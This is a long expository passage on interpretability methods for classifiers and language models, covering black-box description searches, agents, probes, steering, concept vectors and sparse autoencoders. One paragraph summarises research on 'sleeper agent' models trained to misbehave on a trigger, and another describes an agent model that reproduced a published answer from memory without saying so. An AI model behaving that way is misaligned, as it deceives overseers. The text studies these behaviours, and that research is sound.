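Pieces of a photograph are not always meaningful to people. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, test concepts that a person can name, such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses", using only the classifier's outputs. Their method relies on a second network, SigLIP, which measures how well a text matches an image. SigLIP picks the 50 images that best match the concept and finds the patches in each image where the concept appears, usually about 7% of the picture. The program hides those patches and submits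 both versions to the classifier M. The score for the concept is

average of [M(original) − M(hidden)] / standard deviation of these differences

Dividing by the standard deviation lowers the score of concepts whose effect varies a lot from image to image, so a large but variable effect can rank below a small, steady one.

Tokas and colleagues compared their rankings with those from experiments that used more carefully drawn outlines of each concept. For three classifiers of faces, the rank correlations were 0.42 to 0.62, while the best rival method reached 0.32. For everyday scenes, the correlations were only 0.26 to 0.34. The comparison favours Hide and Seek, because the reference experiments also hid parts of images and measured the change in output. To address this, Tokas and colleagues added a coloured block for each class to a growing share of the training images. As the classifiers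 came to rely on the block, the average score for real concepts fell, with correlations of 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for scenes. This is better evidence that the scores track reliance overall, though it doesn't test the score of any single concept.

The method also works on systems that don't output a class. Tokas and colleagues tested ten programs that write captions for photographs of people, and measured whether the captions favoured male words like "he" or female words like "she". A tie pushed nine of the ten programs towards male words, and a toaster pushed eight the same way. A cake pushed seven towards female words. A tie is some evidence of the person's gender, so only the toaster and cake results look like clear signs of bias.

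In another test, Tokas and colleagues studied a program that finds crop fields from two satellite images, one from planting season and one from harvest. They hid each type of land in the first image, the second or both, and compared the results with the unaltered pair in a two-by-two design. Hiding land with a complex mix of crops in only one image had almost no effect, but hiding it in both lowered the program's score for "field" considerably. They conclude that the program has learned that such land looks different in the two seasons. A simpler explanation is that either image is enough by itself, as with the squares of the X-rays.

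Hide and Seek can't test concepts that have no specific location in the image, such as lighting. It also depends on SigLIP to find the right patches, so if SigLIP confuses two concepts, the investigator may hide the wrong one.

### Altered inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Most of these methods can produce inputs unlike anything the classifier trained on. If covering a strawberry's skin with a black square changes the label, the cause may be the missing skin or the strange black square. Tokas and colleagues accept that a flat patch can itself affect a classifier, so their program chooses among seven ways of hiding a concept, including blurring, random noise and reversing the colours. It chooses the one that removes the most of the concept according to SigLIP, which may not be the one that disturbs the classifier least.

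In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) masked words about topics and demographics in people's writing to see whether language models could still predict the writers' personalities. Masking made predictions of extraversion from students' introductions less accurate. Citing earlier work, they caution that a model's behaviour on altered text may not reveal how it reached its original answer.

The objection does not affect a claim that is only about the category's extension, the set of pictures it includes. If the sorter labels a picture of a strawberry with a black square on it "unripe", that picture is outside the learned category of "ripe", however odd it looks. The objection matters when the investigator uses the altered picture to explain the original picture's label.

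A control can help separate the effect of hiding a cue from the effect of the covering itself. Suppose covering the red skin with a square lowers the probability of "ripe" from 0.95 to 0.40, and covering an equal area of background lowers it to 0.85. The square itself accounts for about 0.10 of the first drop, and hiding the skin accounts for the other 0.45. This assumes that the square itself lowers the probability equally in both places, which is more plausible if several kinds of covering give similar results.

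Retraining the classifier on altered inputs would make them familiar, but the investigator would then be studying a different classifier, as with the filtered X-rays. The investigator could instead use natural inputs in which the cues already conflict, such as the ripe green apple and the unripe red blackberry. These need no editing, but an apple and a blackberry also differ in size, shape and surface, so the investigator would no longer be changing one cue at a time.

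## Searching for what a label means

In a cue experiment, an investigator varies a feature suspected of affecting the label, such as texture or eyeglasses. But an investigator with an undocumented classifier that outputs only "0" or "1" may have no particular feature to suspect. Several recent methods start with only such a label and search for a description of what it means, using language models to generate many of the candidate descriptions.

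### Too narrow or too broad

A description such as "ripe fruit" also picks out a set of inputs. Call this set D, and let C be the learned category as before. Precision is the share of D that is in C. Coverage, which statisticians usually call recall, is the share of C that is in D.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses six pictures to show why a test needs both. The pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the system responds to the first three. In the table, overlap is the number of pictures in both C and D, divided by the number in at least one of them.

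| Description | Precision | Coverage | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

If a label means "pet", precision alone can't rule out the narrower description "cat", and coverage alone can't rule out the broader "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 measures of how well a description fits changed when they randomly deleted half of a correct description's examples, or doubled them with random extras. Only five measures, including overlap, clearly passed both tests. Rare categories caused most of the failures. If a label applies to one input in a thousand, a description that also covers one wrong input per thousand is still correct for 99.9% of inputs.

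### From hard labels to words

In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the odd-one-out study, try to work out what a text classifier's labels mean when it returns only a label, without confidence scores. They start from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. A language model writes a sentence for each word, and the team groups the sentences by the label the classifier gives them. Few ordinary sentences trigger a jailbreak detector, which looks for prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules. For rare labels like this, the team adds sentences about related words, paraphrases of the sentences already found and an existing collection of harmful texts.

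The next step measures how firmly each sentence keeps its label. A paraphrasing program converts the sentence into numbers, adds random noise of size α and converts the result back into a sentence. More noise moves the new sentence further from the original. By trial and error, the program finds the largest α at which at least about 70% of the variants still get the original label. This is the sentence's radius, α(s). Each sentence s then gets the score

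R(s) = α(s) + λ · (similarity to its own label's average) + γ · (1 − similarity to the nearest other label's average)

where λ and γ are weights that the investigator chooses. The highest-scoring sentences become the label's prototypes. A language model reads the prototypes and proposes short descriptions, and another model judges which prototypes imply each description. Descriptions that more of the prototypes imply rank higher.

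Du and colleagues tested the method on five public classifiers. For each label, they generated 100 new sentences from the region around the prototypes and counted how many the classifier gave that label.

| Classifier | Labels | Consistency | Examples of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 7 | 91.1% | Joy: "joy, cheerfulness". Neutral: "standards, balance" |
| Sentiment | 5 | 86.6% | Very negative: "theft, fraud". Very positive: "successful, happiness" |
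| Spam | 2 | 96.0% | Spam: "irrationality, trustlessness". Not spam: "brightness, cleanliness" |
| Jailbreak | 2 | 92.0% | Jailbreak: "fulfillment, prerequisites". Clean: "brightness, relaxation" |
| Toxicity | 2 | 95.5% | Toxic: "irrationality, harm". Non-toxic: "responsibility, health" |

The average consistency is 92.24%, and the descriptions of most emotion labels are almost exactly right. The other descriptions are much less useful. Du and colleagues think that "fulfillment, prerequisites" captures the general intent of jailbreak prompts, but it is hard to see how anyone could infer a jailbreak detector from those words. "Brightness" describes the harmless label of both the spam filter and the jailbreak detector, and "irrationality" describes both spam and toxic text. Perhaps these words describe the seed sentences more than the classifiers. A spam filter should pass nearly any ordinary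 sentence, and a language model summarising a batch of pleasant ordinary sentences could well produce "brightness".

High consistency doesn't rule this out. The radius already guarantees that roughly 70% of the variants around a prototype keep the label. A label that the classifier gives to almost everything also scores high easily. For example, the jailbreak detector's label for clean prompts scored 100%, against 84% for its jailbreak label.

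Consistency measures precision. Suppose a spam filter catches equal numbers of prize notices, fake invoices and chain letters, and all the prototypes are prize notices. Every variant could keep the label, giving a consistency of 100%, while two thirds of the category is missing. Du and colleagues want broad coverage, and their stated objective rewards prototypes that are far apart, but the score R(s) does not. R(s) is calculated for each sentence separately and favours sentences close to the label's average, which could easily leave out the chain letters. Du and colleagues also report how varied the sentences are, but this doesn't show how much of the category is still missing.

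The consistency figure also applies only to the sentences, not to the words that describe them. The only check on the words is whether the prototypes imply them, and even a description as vague as "a statement" would pass that check perfectly. Nobody submitted new sentences about brightness and cleanliness, or about darkness and dirt, to see which the spam filter would stop. A few dozen such queries would probably have been enough to reject the description.

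*J-Miner* (2026) applies a more demanding test to rules for text classifiers, though its method for finding the rules needs white-box access. A small separate program checks which of a rule's conditions a text meets, then applies the rule. Its labels matched the original classifier's 91.1% or 93.3% of the time, depending on how the program was trained. Unlike consistency, this agreement rate counts misses as well as false alarms.

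### A classifier without documentation

Du and colleagues also tested their method on a newly uploaded classifier from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models that hosts more than 106,000 text classifiers. The classifier had two labels, "0" and "1", with no explanation of either. The method generated mostly critical sentences for "0", such as one about a company policy that was nasty to employees, and mostly favourable sentences for "1", such as one about a surprisingly delicious meal. They concluded that the classifier detects sentiment.

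To check, they measured how similar the sentences for each label were to the sentences for every label of the five known classifiers.

| Known classifier | Closest label to "0" | Closest label to "1" |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Very negative, 0.36 | Very positive, 0.32 |
| Spam | Not spam, 0.31 | Not spam, 0.24 |
| Toxicity | Non-toxic, 0.28 | Non-toxic, 0.23 |
| Jailbreak | Clean, 0.16 | Jailbreak, 0.25 |
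| Emotion | Sadness, 0.15 | Anger, 0.28 |

Sentiment comes first in both columns, but not by much. For "0", the label "not spam" is only 0.05 behind, and nobody would conclude from this that "0" means "not spam". For "1", the closest emotion is anger, with joy further away, which is odd for a label supposed to mean "positive". Differences of a few hundredths therefore don't seem to reflect meaning very closely.

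The pattern within the sentiment row is better evidence than the scores. The two labels matched opposite extremes of a five-point scale, which would happen only 8% of the time if each match were random. Together with the generated sentences, this makes sentiment a plausible answer. But the comparison could only pick one of five known tasks, and a classifier that separates complaints from other messages might have produced much the same table. The model also has no documentation to check the answer against. A cue experiment could separate some of the possibilities with sentences such as "I loved this film about a terrible war", which has a negative topic and a positive opinion, and "Please refund my order", which is a complaint without any openly negative words.

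### Pictures that raise a score

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches for descriptions of image classes using the classifier's probabilities, without example photographs. The search starts with the prompt "a picture of a random object". An image generator makes an image from the prompt, and the classifier returns a probability for the class under study. The program compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones to see whether the search is improving. It also checks how far the probability is below a target, which determines how big the next change to the prompt should be.

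Each combination has a ready-made instruction. For example, if the probability has risen but is still tiny, the instruction is to try strong changes to the subject and setting. One language model turns the instruction into advice about the current prompt, and another rewrites the prompt in at most 20 words. The generator then draws a picture from the new prompt. The search ends when ten pictures in a row get the right label, or after 1,000 rounds. Each round takes about 15 seconds on two powerful graphics processors, so 1,000 rounds take just over four hours for a single class.

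The program also keeps track of which words worked. When a prompt reaches a probability of 1%, the program splits it into words, has the generator draw each word by itself and records the classifier's probability for each drawing. The five best words form the description. For the class "dog sled", they might include "husky" and "snow" as well as "sled".

Such a list doesn't show whether the classifier needs a husky and snow together or accepts either one. A listed word also may not be enough to produce the label. With 1,000 classes, a word that raises the label's probability from an even share of 0.1% to 1% is a clue to the decision rule, but some other class will usually have a higher probability, so pictures of what the word names may still lie outside the learned category.

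Carnemolla and colleagues tested the method on two classifiers trained on ImageNet: ResNet50, a convolutional network, and ViT, which uses attention. They used 30 classes, half of them chosen for known spurious cues. They compared each description with the official class name, keywords from captions of training photographs, and other photographs of the class. The three rival methods all use the classifier's weights. CLIPDissect and WWW also need a collection of images to find words for individual neurons.

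| Method | Class name: ResNet50 | Class name: ViT | Captions: ResNet50 | Captions: ViT | Photographs: ResNet50 | Photographs: ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDissect | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| WWW | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| DEXTER | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| UNBOX | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Random words | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

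Carnemolla and colleagues mostly call these scores similarities. But random words score 0.03, or about 1 in 30, so the scores are probably the share of classes the descriptions matched correctly. If so, CLIPDissect identified about 23 of the 30 class names for ResNet50, and UNBOX about 19. For ViT, UNBOX identified about 15 and CLIPDissect about 8.

These are good results for a method that uses only probabilities, but they don't show that ViT's internals are uninformative. The bound from Zhong and colleagues implies that extra access can never make the best possible prediction worse, and an investigator with the weights could also run UNBOX. The comparison may also put CLIPDissect at a disadvantage. Four of its five words described neurons in the layer before the output, and only the fifth described the class output itself. This approach works only if single neurons in that layer have clear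 meanings, which may be less true of ViT.

An ablation, in which the researchers switch off parts of a method, suggests that the memory matters. The full method scored 0.90 on class names. Without the memory it scored 0.50, and switching off the control over the size of changes as well left that score unchanged. However, the test covered only ten classes, so each class is worth 0.10, and those classes were evidently easier than most. Carnemolla and colleagues also did not test the memory without the size control, so the results can't show whether the memory works by itself.

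### Waterbirds and CelebA

A further test used two photograph collections with known spurious cues. In the Waterbirds training pictures, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. CelebA contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, and the usual task is to detect blond hair, which correlates with being a woman in the training data. UNBOX starts from a prompt such as "a picture of a bird". Whenever the classifier gives a generated picture a high probability, another model lists five visible details. The most frequent details included "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds.

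Carnemolla and colleagues then used the details to sort the training photographs into groups, including pictures whose background suggested the wrong class. They retrained the classifier with a method that concentrates on the group with the most errors. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on its worst group, for example waterbirds on land.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.6% | 47.7% |
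| Groups found with UNBOX | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Groups from human labels | 89.9% | 90.0% |

The words were good enough to repair the classifier, though its average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.3% to 91.0%. Only the search for words was black-box, because the repair needed the training photographs and a new round of training. The repair is also a fairly easy test of the search, since any words that separate water from land would lead to similar groups. A person who knew only that the classifier sorted birds into waterbirds and landbirds might well suspect the background without running any queries.

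### Rewarding the intended category

All three scores in the UNBOX comparison are calculated without running the classifier. According to a baseline that Carnemolla and colleagues report, copying the official class names would earn a perfect result on the first score and 0.90 on the third.

Suppose the fruit sorter has learned to apply its "ripe" label to anything red. "Red things" is then the correct description of the label, but a score based on similarity to the official name would be higher for "mature fruit", which is false but much closer in meaning to "ripe". The worse the classifier has learned the intended category, the more this kind of score penalizes a correct description.

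Some of UNBOX's findings look like cases of this. For ResNet50, pictures of water, waves or sea animals often triggered the class "snorkel" when no snorkel was present. For ViT, scenes of people typing triggered "space bar" whether or not the key was visible, and classrooms triggered "library". Carnemolla and colleagues point out that a low score may therefore reflect a real bias in the classifier instead of a failure of the method. That is fair, but it also means the scores can't distinguish a biased classifier from a bad description. The captions help only a little, because although a spurious cue should appear in the training photographs, so will many things that the classifier ignores.

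Published explanations can also be unreliable standards for grading new ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are language models that choose and run their own experiments, on the task of describing the internal parts of language models. Earlier researchers had described one part as attending to the previous token. In a check of 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that repeated the published description would have scored better than one that noticed the problem.

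An investigator can test a description of a label, without relying on the label's official name, by using the description to predict the classifier's outputs. If the description is "red things", the investigator submits a fire engine and a green apple and checks whether the classifier applies the label only to the fire engine.

### Agents that test their own guesses

Work on agents of this kind began with systems whose rules the researchers already knew. For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 functions and let language models query them as black boxes. In one example, a function scored single words, and GPT-4 had to find out what it responded to. GPT-4 first tried "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and only "car" got a high score. Among its next words, "bus" scored 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41, and "airplane" and "boat" almost zero. After trying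 motorcycles and submarines, GPT-4 answered that the function responds to ground transport, while the hidden rule was "road transport".

GPT-4, the best agent in the study, still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, partly because of its first guesses. The agents tended to begin with everyday words such as "apple" or "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to spiders or to *The New York Times*. For functions that respond to a topic, GPT-4's success rate was 0.56 when it chose all its own words and 0.89 when it started with a list of ten words, two of them related to the topic. The sorter with one ripe combination in 1,024 poses the same problem. The agents also missed local exceptions, such as a function that returned the capital of every country except those in one region.

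The scoring method made a large difference here too. On functions that rearrange strings of letters, GPT-4 succeeded 82% of the time when a judge only had to use its description to pick the right example out of three, but 23% of the time when Schwettmann and colleagues ran the code it had written to reproduce the function.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to images. The agent, MAIA, can look up the photographs that a system responds to most strongly, generate new pictures and edit existing ones, for instance by adding antelope horns to a horse. The researchers mainly used it to describe single neurons. Reading a neuron's activation takes white-box access, but MAIA then treats the activation like the output of a black box. To test a description, the researchers had another language model write prompts for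 pictures that should or should not activate the neuron. MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than those of an older method that only looked at a fixed set of photographs, and often about as well as human experts' descriptions. MAIA still needed human supervision, because it tended to look for confirmation of its first idea and to draw conclusions from a few pictures.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, made the prediction test part of the search. Their agent, SAIA, looks for features that affect an image classifier's score for a known class. After reaching a conclusion, it generates ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. If the two sets' scores don't differ enough, it starts another round. In one run, it first concluded that a teddy bear detector gave higher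 scores to bears in educational settings. In the test pictures, bears in direct contact with a child scored highest, so SAIA revised its conclusion.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial classifiers, each of which lowered its score when a chosen feature was missing. SAIA's descriptions predicted the scores better with each round, and better than descriptions from an agent like MAIA. But a judge that knew the true rule preferred SAIA's description over each rival's only about 60% of the time, even when the classifiers depended strongly on the feature.

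Ten more classifiers each depended on two features. SAIA found both features in four of the five classifiers that required both, but in only one of the five that accepted either. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent stops once it has found one feature. A numerical example shows why its own test lets it stop. Suppose SAIA concludes that a bench detector prefers wooden benches, and generates images of ten wooden benches and ten metal ones, with one wooden bench and one metal bench on a beach.

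| True rule | Wooden benches that score high | Metal benches that score low | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden and on a beach | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 11 of 20 |
| Wooden or on a beach | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

In the first case the description is too broad, and the poor result prompts SAIA to try again. In the second case it is too narrow, but this barely affects the test result because few of the pictures show metal benches on beaches.

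Other tests that generate their own inputs have the same weakness, and Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that they generally favour descriptions that are too specific. The prompts produce inputs that fit the description, but measuring coverage requires inputs that the classifier accepts, whether or not they fit. An investigator could get these by running the classifier on a large independent collection of inputs, then check how many of the inputs given the label fit the description. If the label applies to one input in a thousand, finding 100 examples takes about 100,000 queries. The collection also has to contain the unexpected members of the category, which no method can guarantee.

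Researchers still use these agents. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to name visual concepts inside a network, with up to 25 rounds of experiments for each concept. Related agents audit language models for hidden behaviour, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that such agents can also work from behaviour alone.

### What the tools contribute

The image generator's learned associations between objects and backgrounds also affect the results. A prompt for a duck will probably produce a picture that includes water. Even if the classifier recognises ducks by their bills, the pictures with the highest probabilities will be full of water, and a count of visible details will rank "water" near the top. The word "water" in UNBOX's results for waterbirds is therefore weak evidence by itself that the classifier uses the background, and there is no control with ducks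 on grass. Other work has shown, however, that classifiers trained on Waterbirds do use the background.

A cue can also be missed if the generator never varies it. Li and colleagues built a tie detector that gave higher scores when a man wore the tie. Their image generator almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie", so the first pictures contained nothing to compare. When they varied how often the generator drew men, SAIA found the rule every time, but it needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men. In another test, they replaced half of SAIA's prompts with blanks, so the generator drew unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials and could often work around bad pictures by editing real photographs.

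Some features are hard to describe in a prompt. UNBOX failed on "howler monkey", a class whose training photographs often show dense foliage. Carnemolla and colleagues think the classifier relies on subtle textures and shapes in the leaves, which a 20-word prompt can't specify. A search through language is also likely to miss the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found, because these have no names.

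Real photographs provide a partial check on SAIA's conclusions, which included that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classrooms and that YOLOv8, a program that detects objects in traffic scenes, recognises pedestrians partly by crosswalks. Li and colleagues found photographs with and without each cue, and the scores differed in the expected direction for all five classes they tried. But the gap for pedestrians rose from 0.21 in generated pictures to 0.42 in photographs, while the gap for teachers shrank from 0.05 to 0.02. Generated pictures seem to show reasonably well which cues matter here, but not how much they matter. Photographs are an imperfect standard too, since pedestrians on crosswalks may also be closer to the camera or easier to see.

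Language models also start with expectations about the answer. SAIA did worse on classifiers whose rules went against stereotypes, such as a tie detector biased towards women, than on those that followed them. In a more extreme case, Haklay and colleagues found that the language model behind their agent, Claude Opus 4.1, could reproduce the published explanation of one of the six mechanisms it was supposed to investigate, including the positions of the parts, without running any experiments. Its output during the investigation contained no mention of recognising the task.

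Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on its experiments by mixing increasing amounts of scrambled data into the results. Accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled data made up about 70% of the mixture, and then it fell sharply. The agent was therefore using the experiments, but accuracy may have held up before that point either because the agent relied on memory or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

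The same control would suit Label Forensics and UNBOX. An investigator could rerun the whole search with the classifier's answers shuffled among the inputs. The shuffled answers would contain no information about the spam filter's rule, so if the search still produced "brightness" as the description of a harmless e-mail, that description would have come from the seed sentences and the language model.

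## Reading categories from internal representations

An investigator with white-box access can record the classifier's internal activity between the input photograph and the output "ripe". Researchers usually start with h, the list of activations at one layer. In a large language model, h contains thousands of numbers for each token. Nobody can identify a category just by looking at these numbers, so researchers either decide in advance what to look for or have a computer find patterns, which they then name.

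### Linear probes and control tasks

The simplest method is the linear activation probe, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines as

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here ŷ is the probe's prediction, W and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and g converts the total into a probability. For a yes-or-no property, W is a single list of weights, w.

Suppose one layer of the fruit sorter has two neurons, whose activations equal redness, r, and the other signs of ripeness, s. The next layer ignores s and outputs "ripe" if r is above 0.5. A probe trained on many kinds of fruit might end up with w = (0, 10) and b = −5. For the ripe green apple, with r = 0.1 and s = 0.9, the total is 10 × 0.9 − 5 = 4, which g converts to a probability of 0.98 that the apple is ripe. The sorter labels the same apple "unripe" because r is below 0.5.

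Some of a probe's accuracy may also come from the probe itself, because it learns from labels too. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this. In their experiments on language, each word got a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing connects such labels except the words themselves, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

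selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe must detect fruit with stones, using photographs of 40 varieties. For the control task, each variety gets a random label, A or B. A probe that scores 95% on stones and 90% on the random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, and may have mostly memorised the varieties. One that scores 93% and 55% is less accurate but provides better evidence that the internal representations distinguish fruit with stones. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes and small neural networks predicted parts of speech about equally well, but that the small networks were much less selective. This is one reason many researchers prefer linear probes.

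Networks with random weights provide another baseline, since even an untrained layer passes on some of its input. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine image networks, using both trained and random weights. They attributed the difference to learning, and its size varied between network designs. If a probe predicts ripeness as well from random activations as from trained ones, the information probably just passed through from the pixels. A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing, since Spiridonov and colleagues recovered more with larger decoders from layers that compress their input heavily.

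Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) turn these worries into two conditions in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They count an internal model as "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input, and as "emergent" only if no simple function could read it from the output. Redness in the fruit sorter would fail the first condition, because a weighted sum of pixel values already gives it. Anything near the last layer that matches the sorter's own label would fail the second.

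### Changing an activation

The central objection to activation probes is that even a selective probe may find information the network never uses, as with s in the two-neuron layer. Zhou and Srikumar (2023), in *METAPROBE*, trained 1,010 classifiers on each combination of dataset and representation, then used geometric features, such as the distances between clusters of examples, to predict the classifiers' own labels instead of the true ones. Those labels are closer to the learned category, but this only partly answers the objection because a feature can predict a label without causing it.

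A more direct test is to change the activations and see whether the output changes. In amnesic probing, the investigator removes whatever lies along the probe's direction w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

In the two-neuron layer, this sets s to zero and leaves r unchanged. No labels change, which is correct for a sorter that uses only redness.

Now suppose the sorter uses the mixed rule, 0.7r + 0.3s > 0.5. Removing s lowers the ripe strawberry's score from 0.90 to 0.63, which is still above 0.5, so both the ripe and the unripe strawberry keep their labels. An investigator who tested only strawberries would conclude that the sorter ignores s. But the ripe apricot's score falls from 0.55 to 0.28, and its label flips. The investigator sees the effect of an intervention in the outputs, so an intervention needs well-chosen inputs just as much as a behavioural probe does.

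Activation patching replaces part of one input's activations with the same part from another input. Giving an unripe apricot (r = 0.4, s = 0.1) the s of a ripe one raises its score from 0.31 to 0.55, so this part of the activations is enough to change the label. Steering instead adds a vector v, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

h̃ = h + αv

The vector is often the average activation for one group of inputs minus the average for another. In 2017, researchers found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The network produced negative text when they fixed the neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call this a causal model, though an incomplete one, because sentiment alone rarely determines the next character.

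Interventions avoid some of the problems of editing photographs, because changing r changes only r. But a real network seldom has one neuron for redness, and removing a direction may also remove other information or leave some redness behind. If the network stores the same information twice, removing one copy changes nothing, as with the nine squares of the X-rays. The altered activations may also differ from any that a real photograph produces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore treats successful steering as evidence of influence, not as an explanation of the mechanism.

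For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the network uses the information. The survey describes a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The researchers took a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous and subtracted the average activations after "no" from those after "yes". The resulting direction separated triggered from normal inputs with a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. This is useful for an alarm, but it is weaker evidence that the model represents danger, because the researchers thought the two groups of activations were so far apart that many other directions would have separated them.

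### Concept vectors

TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", combines a probe with a very small intervention. Been Kim and colleagues at Google introduced it in 2018. To find out whether stripes matter to an image classifier's "zebra" label, the investigator collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at some layer. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the striped side. For each picture x of a zebra, the investigator computes

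S(x) = (gradient of the zebra score with respect to h) · v

The sign of S(x) shows whether a tiny step towards "striped" would raise or lower the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. The investigator repeats the process with different random pictures and compares the resulting TCAV scores with those from vectors trained to separate one random set from another, because a meaningless vector could get a high score by chance.

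TCAV partly addresses the objection to probes, because the gradient along a direction is zero if later layers don't use that direction. But the TCAV score is the percentage of inputs for which the gradient is positive, so it doesn't reflect the gradient's size. Under the mixed rule, the gradient of 0.7r + 0.3s is 0.7 along redness and 0.3 along ripeness for every fruit, so both score 100%, even though redness has more than twice the effect.

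The choice of examples can cause a worse error. Suppose the sorter's score depends only on r, and the investigator illustrates ripeness by contrasting ripe strawberries with unripe ones. Redness and ripeness differ equally between the two sets, so v is about (0.71, 0.71). S(x) is then 0.71 for every fruit, and TCAV wrongly indicates that ripeness matters to the sorter. If the examples also included ripe green apples and unripe red blackberries, v could be (0, 1) and S(x) would be zero. A spurious cue in the concept pictures has the same effect as one in the classifier's training data, so even with white-box access, the investigator needs to look for examples where one cue is present without the other.

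### Geography in the activations

Geography is a rare case where internal and external methods for studying language models' knowledge can be compared on similar subject matter. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 the names of places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. The predictions formed a recognisable map of the world.

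A 2024 post, *There is a globe in your LLM*, repeated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained a probe to predict each landmark's position on a globe as three-dimensional coordinates (x, y, z). It used Gurnee and Tegmark's set of about 40,000 landmarks, minus about 7,000 whose country the model couldn't name correctly. On landmarks the probe had not trained on, the predicted positions were on average 535 miles from the true ones, measured in a straight line through the Earth. This is roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin.

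The flat map and the globe both came from linear probes on activations, and they differ because the probes were trained on different labels. Suppose the activations contained only each landmark's country, with a separate direction for every country. A linear probe could then give each country any position specified in the labels, whether on a flat map, a globe, or a map that places France next to Peru. The average error of 535 miles is nearly the width of France, so it doesn't by itself show that the activations contain much more than the country.

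A control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang would move every country to a random position and retrain the probe. If the error stayed low, the probe would be reading country names and getting the geography from the labels. In a related test, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. The probe tended to put the missing places in roughly the right positions relative to one another, but not in absolute terms. They took this as weak evidence that the model has geographical features of its own, and that the probe memorises how to convert them into human coordinates.

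It is also unclear how much the model had to learn. Commenters on the post pointed out that much simpler programs give similar maps, because texts tend to mention nearby places together. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg make the same point about Gurnee and Tegmark's result. If the statistics of the text already contain a rough linear map, then finding one in the activations doesn't show that the network built it.

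The land-or-water maps involve no fitting, unlike the globe probe. The probe has three outputs and reads 4,096 activations, so the computer adjusts 12,291 numbers until the predicted positions match the true ones as closely as possible. In the land-or-water test, the experimenter supplies the coordinates in the question and doesn't adjust the answers to match the real coastlines, even when a small model labels the whole planet as land. The maps therefore show what the model can use when someone asks, which a probe can't show.

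The two methods also test different abilities. The probe goes from a name to a position, while the question goes from a position to a type of surface. A model could place the London Eye accurately and still fail to connect "15° north, 12° east" with anything it has learned about Africa. It could also answer the land question from memorised tables of coordinates without connecting them to the names of landmarks. The same model could therefore produce a good globe and a poor land map. An investigator could test for a link between the two by asking about a point in the Sahara, shifting the activations along the probe's direction for longitude, and checking whether the answer changes to "water" roughly where the Atlantic begins.

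### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors can find only the categories that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, searches for patterns without labels. It is a small network that converts the activations into a longer list z and then back again:

z = ReLU(Ah + a), ĥ = Bz + c

Training adjusts A, B, a and c to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ · (sum of the numbers in z)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second pushes most of z to zero, so only a few entries, which researchers call features, are active for each input. Researchers name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes for general readers an early experiment on a language model with 512 neurons, in which researchers tried between about 2,000 and 100,000 features. Many of the features,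 unlike the neurons, seemed to have one specific meaning.

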